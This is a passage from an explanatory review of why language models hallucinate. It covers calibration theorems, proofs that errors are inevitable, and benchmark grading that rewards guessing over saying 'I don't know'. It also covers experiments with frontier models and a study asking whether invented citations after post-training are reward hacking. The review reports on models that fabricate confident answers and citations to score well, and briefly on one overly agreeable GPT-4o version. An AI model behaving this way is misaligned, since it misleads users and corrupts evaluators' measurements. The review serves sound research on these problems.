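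Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The researchers trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model picks the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give one comedy the year of another. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

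A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton can be consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate and can account for the difference. Miao and Kearns found that the proportions varied considerably between types of model and data, so their results support the direction of the relationship better than any particular number.

They then fine-tuned four transformer models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer false statements. They also tried to miscalibrate the models by repeating a small part of the training data. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%, while accuracy when prompted for specific facts stayed about the same.

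This is good evidence that calibration matters as the theorem predicts, because the researchers changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. It is weaker evidence for a practical remedy. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots than the T5 models are, late repetition made hallucination worse and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. All four models are very small by current standards, and the biographies were artificial. The journal identifies the reviewers by initials and affiliation, and they were evidently Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem being tested.

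### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Miao and Kearns acknowledge that repeating some facts may lead the model to favor them whenever it writes freely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) have studied a general form of this trade-off between validity and breadth. According to OpenAI's summary, they prove that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses.

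A model asked to name rivers could avoid errors by always answering the Nile, the Danube or the Amazon, but it would never mention most of the world's rivers. If it also offers names that merely resemble those of rivers, some will be invented. These theorems do not show that false statements are inevitable, because a developer can avoid them by accepting a narrower range of output.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a ground-truth function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from the correct one for at least one input, however much training it has had.

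Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and then number all possible inputs. They define the correct answer to input 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The class can include every model that runs in a realistic amount of time, whatever its architecture or training data.

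The result is stronger if we define the correct answer to input n to differ from the outputs of the first n models on the list. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many inputs. Model 5, for example, is wrong on input 5 and every later one.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a "truth" constructed to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This argument does not show that birthdays, drug doses or any other facts people ask about are arranged to contradict the models.

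*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that, with suitable algorithms and enough good data, a model's probability of hallucinating can be brought as close to zero as one likes. This is compatible with the theorem that models make infinitely many errors, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million words long, but people almost never type one.

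This positive result is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes no pattern in the facts. "Enough" data would therefore presumably have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask, and such data would lack one-off facts. The paper is still right that hallucinations common enough to cause trouble result from the data or the algorithm, not from diagonalization.

Other proofs start from problems that no program can solve in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A model that always answers "yes" or "no" must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues add that a finite model cannot store unlimited arbitrary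 facts, so it must compress them and will lose some.

All these arguments count at least some abstentions as failures. Mohsin and colleagues write that a model which refuses to answer a halting question reveals "incompleteness". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) discusses a prompt that asks a model for a sentence it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is wrong whenever it is not the single correct output.

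These refusals are not hallucinations if a hallucination is a false statement presented as true. A model that says it cannot tell whether a program will halt has not said anything false. If "I don't know" were an acceptable reply to every input, diagonalization would fail, because a simple program could always give that reply. These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they do not show that models must make things up.

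### What abstaining costs

OpenAI makes the same reply in a preprint, concluding that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A developer could connect a database of questions and answers to a calculator and have the system say "I don't know" to everything else. This system could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate if the database were correct.

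This system is consistent with Theorem 1 because its *δ* is large. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, and a model has memorized every birthday in its training text and abstains on the rest. It gives its chosen reply a probability of 1, so all of its output lies above the cutoff. About 20% of replies in the training distribution are dates the model has never seen, and these lie below the cutoff. The gap, *δ*, is therefore about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate in the formula. The lower limit on the error rate is then no longer positive, so the model's error rate can be zero.

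Calibration in the theorem concerns how closely a model's distribution of replies matches that of the training text. To know when to abstain, a model needs a different kind of calibration, which is the ability to estimate accurately how likely each of its answers is to be right. A model could make very accurate estimates and use them to abstain far more often than human writers do. Its distribution of replies would then differ from that of the training text, so it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense.

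Almost nobody would want to use the database. Real systems abstain less crudely, but Kalai and colleagues report figures showing that abstaining more can still mean fewer correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%.

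The two models may differ in knowledge, so comparing GPT-5-mini with itself is more informative. When the researchers added an instruction to guess, its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. Without that instruction, it had given about six fewer correct answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Abstaining therefore seems well justified, although it left nearly two thirds of the questions unanswered.

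How much a model loses by declining to answer depends on how often the withheld answers would have been right. GPT-5-mini's guesses on these questions were mostly wrong. If a model would have been right four times out of five on the questions it declined, it would lose four right answers for each wrong one it avoided.

### The objection from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that developers cannot train a model to abstain reliably. They build on their earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, which attributes hallucination to the transformer architecture. In their account, a transformer's continuations tend to be accurate where the training text is dense, but where the text is sparse, the transformer fills the gap with something that fits the surrounding pattern.

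Up to this point, Ackermann and Emanuilov agree with the statistical account more than their title suggests, since both predict that models will fabricate claims about rarely mentioned things. The main disagreement is over whether a model can detect that it has reached a gap in its training text. Ackermann and Emanuilov say it cannot, because a low probability for a token reflects only a lack of precedent in the text, not the model's awareness that it doesn't know. They conclude that changing incentives, prompts or fine-tuning can alter how often a model guesses but cannot remove the cause.

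Their evidence comes from tests of a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any answer it cannot confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, every answer that passed was correct. This result is useful for anyone designing a system in a field with a complete and accurate database. But a filter that passes only what a correct database confirms will block false answers almost by definition. The argument requires an external check to be necessary, and the tests show only that it is sufficient.

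A transformer must always generate something, but it can generate "I don't know," which is also a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce this answer, but object that it does so by following patterns, without any grasp of what it does not know. Users only need the model to give this answer at the right times. GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong, which is hard to explain if it had no usable signal of its own reliability. Experiments on models' internal states test more directly for such a signal.

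Architecture also cannot be the whole cause. Miao and Kearns's bigram models contain no transformer, yet they produced more false records as singletons became more common. Theorem 1 likewise applies to any model fitted to text. The architectural account is partly right, because letter counting shows that the way a model represents text can add errors. Ackermann and Emanuilov are also right that rewarding abstention does not give a model more access to facts, and that no known incentive guarantees zero errors. But incentives can still change the error rate. On SimpleQA, a single sentence about scoring changed it from 20.8% to 76.7%.

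### From base models to finished products

The theory describes base models under simplified conditions, and most of the simplifications make its minimum error rates too low. Real training data contain mistakes, people can state the same fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to raise the error rate. At least one simplification makes the minimum too high, because real facts are seldom completely arbitrary. A model may infer something about a person's age or nationality from a first name, even if it cannot infer a birthday.

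The theorem is hard to apply to an assistant that has been through post-training, mainly because nothing in post-training keeps *δ* small. A large *δ* can mean that the model abstains more than its training text does, which reduces errors, or that it is overconfident in its guesses, which does not. In both cases the formula gives little or no lower limit on the error rate. The theorem therefore cannot predict the error rate of ChatGPT or Claude, and a low error rate in such a product would not refute it.

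The definition of an error also ignores differences that users care about. OpenAI notes that its framework counts a response with one falsehood the same as a response with many. A slightly wrong date also counts as much as an invented criminal conviction. In a long answer, even a low error rate per detail can produce many responses that count as errors. If each of 30 details in a biography had an independent 1% chance of being false, about 26% of the biographies would contain at least one error, although 99% of the details would be true.

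The proof explains where false statements come from, but not why assistants still make them after post-training, when developers can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues address that with a separate argument about tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

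## How scoring and further training reward guessing

In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A developer who wants a high score therefore has reason to prefer a model that guesses. They compare such a model to a student who bluffs on a written exam. Students learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, they add, whereas developers judge models mainly by tests.

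### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is much lower. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about someone's birthday guesses "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about ten right and outscore a model that always abstained, because its roughly 3,640 wrong answers would lose no points.

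Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible responses. A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. There are only finitely many plausible responses and at least one is correct, so the model must assign at least one of them a probability above zero of being correct. Giving that response has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because a search may fail to settle the question.

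A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

With a penalty of 3, the model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Answering pays only if *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Examiners can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a test-taker should again answer only when more than 75% sure.

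Scoring tests to discourage guessing is not new. The preprint mentions India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among the tests that have taken points off for wrong answers or, equivalently, given credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the idea of stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Researchers who penalize language models for errors have usually applied the penalty afterwards, without telling the model. The right penalty also depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a model that holds back enough uncertain answers to suit elevator questions will score lower on a test designed for acronyms than a model that guesses more. Stating the penalty in every question would in principle let the same model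 do best on both tests.

### Which tests give credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combined existing tests, three of which appeared on both, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each ran their own test. Nine of the ten tests gave no credit for "I don't know".

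The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A model that says "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one that makes up an answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also requires models to state their confidence, and its published results include a calibration error, but this does not replace a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have a perfect calibration score if it answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time.

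Binary grading does less damage on some of these tests than on others. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. A programmer can often run tests on a proposed fix before using it, so a failed attempt may do little harm. Jackson and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that attempts that might not work can be useful in coding but that a model should never make up facts. The survey is also small, and its researchers chose which leaderboards to include. In HELM's much larger collection, they found some tests that accept "I don't know", including one on social bias in which it is often the correct answer.

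Accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order even on questions of fact. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, was less accurate than o4-mini, which almost never did. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would have scored about −5 and o4-mini about −56. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could evidently answer slightly more questions correctly, but its abstentions had lowered its original accuracy score.

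### An experiment with four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy for hallucination. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

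The researchers first ran the test without mentioning any scoring rule. They reported each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer. Accuracy minus that score is the share of questions the model answered wrongly. For GPT-5 without the check, that share is 0.49 − 0.05, or 44%. The researchers then repeated the test with open rubrics. Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it.

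| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Open-rubric score, no penalty | Open-rubric score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

With the check, all four models gave fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the harm must be more than about half as great as the good. A developer who looked only at accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, would have rejected the check for all four models.

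With open rubrics, the check improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. But the instructions for the test with no penalty told the models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed. The small gains on that test show that a second attempt can help a model guess, not that a model can now abstain without losing correct answers.

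A penalty for errors would have favored the check even without an open rubric. When errors lost one point and no rule was stated, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. An open rubric removes the need to choose between an accurate model and a cautious one, because the same model can guess when the question calls for it and abstain when it does not. Claude Opus 4.5 did this to some extent. It left about a third of the questions unanswered when no rule was stated, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

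With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylized. They used default settings and did not train anything, so the results show which choice would score better, not what any company chose. The check also requires running the model three times for each question, and neither scoring method accounts for the extra computation.

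### How a score can affect training

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three points at which a reward for guessing might matter: training, the choice of which model to release, and the design of the finished product. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with choices made during development. Developers try out data, architectures and training methods and keep whatever raises scores, so binary tests can favor guessing even if nobody trains a model on the test questions.

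The effect is more direct when developers use a test's questions for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. Ravikumar discusses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One common method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and any reply without the correct number earns zero.

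A model that attempts one problem ten times might answer correctly once, answer wrongly seven times and abstain twice. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the average reward is 0.1. The correct answer is 0.9 above average, while the wrong answers and the abstentions are each 0.1 below, so training discourages them equally. If wrong answers instead lose a point, the average falls to −0.6. The abstentions, still at zero, are then 0.6 above average and the wrong answers are 0.4 below, so training on the same ten attempts would make the model abstain more often.

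Several studies suggest that post-training has such effects. Ravikumar cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who gave questions that a model should decline to reasoning models and to similar models without reasoning training. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, though the average covers only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, even though the training problems involved no tools. Ravikumar interprets this as a general habit of always producing an answer. That would explain the result, but Yin and colleagues also found that the training disturbed the models' internal signals about which tools were reliable, which is closer to what the defect explanation describes.

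Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined four families of small open models whose developers had published versions from successive stages of post-training. The paper measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen option, minus the share of questions it got right. Overconfidence was about nine percentage points higher after training on preferences between answers than after the preceding stage, in which the models learned from examples. Training on preferences need not involve benchmark scores, so binary tests are probably not the only part of post-training that encourages confident errors.

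### OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025

The best-known increase in errors came with two reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1, on PersonQA, the company's internal test of publicly available facts about people.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. The result for o3 was more surprising, since o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but that it needed more research to understand the cause.

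The figures support this explanation if both percentages are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be. In that case, o1 answered 63 of every 100 questions and o3 answered 92, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o3 was clearly better by accuracy, but if each error had lost a point, o1 would have scored higher, 31 to 26.

This is what the guessing argument predicts, but it's weak evidence that benchmark scoring was responsible. OpenAI did not say what rewards it used in training o3. The difference was also much smaller on SimpleQA, where the error rate rose from 44% to 51%. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

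OpenAI's next generation of models reversed the pattern in at least one case. In the company's own SimpleQA comparison, the smaller reasoning version of GPT-5 was wrong on 26% of questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini, though the two models answered nearly the same share correctly. But two later flagship models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, went back to guessing. On most of the AA-Omniscience questions they did not answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. Reasoning training therefore does not determine how often a model guesses, and the 2025 figures are weak evidence about any current model.

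### Other reasons to build a model that guesses

Companies competing on the same leaderboards have built models that guess at very different rates, which suggests that binary tests were not the main influence. When Jackson and colleagues launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer to fewer than three in ten of the questions it failed to get right. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Accuracy tests may have pushed all the companies toward guessing, but the companies still had considerable choice over how often their models guessed.

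OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. Measuring how strong those incentives are would require evidence from inside the companies. One useful test would be to train two copies of a large model in the same way, except that only one is rewarded for abstaining, and then see which one the company preferred to release.

Even without a leaderboard, the company might well choose a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. People who get as many refusals as GPT-5-mini gave on SimpleQA may switch to a competitor. Users also notice every refusal but rarely find out that a fluent answer was wrong. Training on human approval can add to the pressure by rewarding replies that please people, as it did when one version of GPT-4o became too agreeable. Neither paper by Kalai and colleagues measures what users prefer. If users prefer a confident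 guess, new scoring rules will affect the rankings more than the products.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated penalty are more realistic in one respect, since ordinary users don't state one when they ask a question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 evaluation of products that look up documents before answering, takes off four points for a wrong answer but does not tell the products about this rule. Under the rule, answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. This measures how cautious a product is as sold. A test that states the penalty measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes, which matters most to a deployer who writes the instructions for a product.

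### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The four models in the Nature experiment adjusted somewhat, but Moon found almost no adjustment in small models. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). When the instructions set the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%.

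That jump alone does not show that the models understood the stakes. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the models also abstained less at the higher threshold. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, because a model declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one. These reversals affected up to 40% of a model's questions.

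This might have happened because the models were poor judges of their own reliability, so Moon also showed them a proposed answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked them to decide whether to give the answer. On Moon's scale, a model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The models averaged 0.04, so they apparently could not apply the rule even when they did not have to estimate the probability.

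Larger models do better, but not reliably. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty in otherwise identical prompts, and by Moon's summary, the models abstained at nearly the same rate throughout. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the confidence each model had reported, so the reports contained useful information that the models did not act on. In another study that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

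*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models an "I don't know" option and various penalties, including one of 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. According to Moon, stated penalties changed the models' behavior only partly. The same paper also tested penalties in training. A single model trained to respond to different stated penalties responded only weakly. Models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they outperformed a threshold applied outside the model. For now, a developer who wants a cautious model probably has to build the penalty into training or the surrounding software, because describing it in the prompt is not enough.

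The case for open rubrics still holds, though this finding complicates it. A test that states its penalties would reveal the failure Moon found if the testers report both how often models abstain and how abstention changes with the stakes.

### Changes to scoring in 2026

At least one prominent leaderboard has changed its scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company added AA-Omniscience to its main index in January 2026 and dropped three older tests, including the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. In the current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

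That 5% can affect the ranking when scores are close. If Claude Fable 5.2 cut its rate from 57% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% with no loss of accuracy, it would gain about 2.7 points on the 100-point index. Most other tests in the index still grade tasks pass or fail. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and gives no credit for "I don't know", although models are prompted for a confidence score.

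The new component can also make the index reward an abstention more than a right answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and gives no full answer to the other 9. Turning one wrong answer into an abstention would add about 0.24 points to its index score, while turning it into a right answer would add only about 0.21. The right answer raises accuracy, but the component divides wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, which a right answer reduces. The rate of wrong answers therefore falls less than it would with an abstention. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes separately does not have this problem, because it counts right and wrong answers against the same total.

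Other reforms have stayed outside the main rankings. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, that gives no credit for any task containing a material hallucination, but the result does not count toward its index. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark also covers hedging, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5 was sometimes more cautious on it than its competitors. According to a 2025 Stanford report quoted in OpenAI's preprint, hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. In September 2026, Ravikumar still found no credit for abstaining in what he calls the four dominant benchmarks, but his list consists of older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so it doesn't reflect the change at Artificial Analysis.

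Giving credit for abstention also requires defining it, which is harder for agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks they should have declined. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent took no harmful step but also did not mention the problem. The benchmark counts this as failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Giving these runs full credit would have raised the score of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24 percentage points on the benchmark's main measure and noticeably changed the rankings.

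There is less evidence of change inside the companies. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This is a step toward the reform they want, though it does not show what Anthropic rewards in training. The largest change in behavior came from Google. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Gemini 3 Flash gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 91% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right, while two Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%. The questions changed between those tests, but hardly enough to explain such a drop. Google might have rewarded abstention in training or added a check like the one in the Nature experiment.

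## Experiments on whether a model lacks knowledge or is pushed to guess

A model that lacks a fact and a model that training has pushed to guess can give the same false answer. If a chatbot invents a court case, its developer cannot tell from the reply whether to add more case law to the training data or stop rewarding answers that merely look well sourced. Usually both causes contribute, because the model cannot produce the right answer and tries to answer anyway.

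Researchers can test whether missing knowledge or pressure to guess explains a change in errors by varying one and holding the other fixed. For example, instructing GPT-5-mini to guess sharply raised its wrong answers on SimpleQA, and a sentence in a prompt does not remove facts from a model. Knowledge is harder to hold fixed when researchers change the training instead of the prompt.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

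In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced, and the goal is an answer that is well sourced. Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before querying any model, which made it hard to pick a favorable test afterwards.

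The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each domain, 100 questions ask for well-known works, 100 for real but obscure works, and 100 for works that do not exist. The obscure works have 2 to 49 citations, and a model has probably not memorized them. Naboulsi searched legal and scholarly databases to make sure no real work had a title similar to the nonexistent ones.

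Twelve open models answered the questions. They have between 8 and 70 billion parameters and form three families, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and one on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Each family contains a base model and one version from each of three successive stages of post-training. The model imitates example answers in the first stage and learns from preferences between answers in the second, and the third stage produces the final release. Versions within a family should have nearly the same knowledge, since most of it comes from pretraining.

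Each model answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 replies in total. Software extracted the citations and looked them up in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the databases could not confirm.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of replies with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of the rise happened in the first stage, in which models imitate examples and receive no reward for their own attempts, so any rewards used later can't explain most of it. The share barely differed between the second and third stages.

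The base models rarely cited anything, so their 4.8% rate does not show that they cite accurately. Averaged over the four prompts, about 15% of their replies contained a citation, compared with about 74% for the post-trained versions, and a reply without citations counted as free of inventions. Naboulsi therefore treats the base rate as a floor. Post-training made the models cite more often, including works they could not identify correctly.

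Naboulsi had predicted that invented citations would increase most on the obscure questions. Models cannot produce a correct citation for either obscure or unanswerable questions, so if they invent citations only because they cannot retrieve real ones, they should behave much the same on both. If post-training rewards plausible inventions, Naboulsi reasoned, models should invent citations most often on the obscure questions.

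The prediction failed because invention rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones. With twelve models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. The estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

This result counts against the idea that models invent citations mainly where they are least likely to be caught. It is weaker evidence against a general habit of citing. A grader who never checks references would be just as satisfied with an invented citation on an unanswerable question, so rewarding citations could increase invention on all kinds of questions, which is roughly what happened.

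### What happens when a user asks for citations

The study's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One version of each question had no further instructions, and another included a request for at least two academic citations. The figures are the estimated shares of replies with an invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
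| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base models, after the addition | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained models, after the addition | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

In the original twelve models, the request therefore changed the rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models. With fifteen models, the difference shrank to 41.5 points because the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one. Its observed rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi does not know why. The large rise in post-trained models held in both sets.

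The third prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs without mentioning sources, to test whether requests for sources increase invented citations only because longer answers leave more room for mistakes. Post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of these replies, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt requested citations, so length alone does not explain the effect.

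The number of citations explains more of the effect. A reply counted as containing an invention if any citation in it was false, so replies with more citations were more likely to be counted. When Naboulsi adjusted for this number, the effect became much smaller but did not disappear.

The fourth prompt told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all twelve models, 32% of replies included at least one citation, down from 68% under the neutral prompt. As with GPT-5-mini, a sentence about what the user wanted greatly changed how often the models tried to answer.

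### "Possibly, but not proven"

To test whether an ordinary reward could favor this behavior, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the works existed. The model preferred the post-trained reply to the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only about 52% when both replies had the same number of citations. Such a grader rewards the number of citations and gives almost no weight to how scholarly they look.

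Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". The experiments show that post-trained models invent more and that a careless grader would reward them for it. They do not show that such a reward caused the behavior, because Naboulsi compared finished models and did not vary their training. Learning to follow instructions would produce the same pattern, since a model that does so but cannot check references will invent two citations when a user asks for them.

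The difference between obedience and reward hacking matters less for choosing between the defect and design explanations than it does for Naboulsi's question. Either way, a choice about training led models to make false statements about things they didn't know, which base models mostly did not do. The study is therefore fairly good evidence for the design explanation in general, but weak evidence that rewards in particular caused the false statements.

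The exact percentages are uncertain. Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to check the automatic grading, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. In a blind check of 150 citations, the grading flagged about 78% of those Naboulsi had labeled as invented, and about 78% of its flags matched Naboulsi's labels. The language model that reviewed citations also became more likely to label them as invented partway through the work, although tests found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Under the originally registered grading rules, which left some mistakes uncorrected, the 47.8-point difference would have been 33.5 points.

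The models are also modest by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 72 billion parameters, none can search the web in this experiment, and none is a closed commercial model. A frontier model could know many more of the obscure works or decline more often, so the 56.7% can't be used to estimate what a ChatGPT or Claude user would encounter.

### Comparing prompts and comparing models

Researchers can also look for the cause of errors by testing what changes the error rate. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, gave five open models the same tasks in five styles of prompt. Vague or misleading prompts produced errors in 38.3% of replies, compared with 18.1% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' average error rates ranged from 23.2% to 31.3%, so in these figures the prompt made more difference than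 the choice of model.

The researchers then tried to say, for each model, whether its hallucinations came mainly from prompts or from the model itself. They defined prompt sensitivity as the average distance between a model's error rate on each prompt style and its overall mean:

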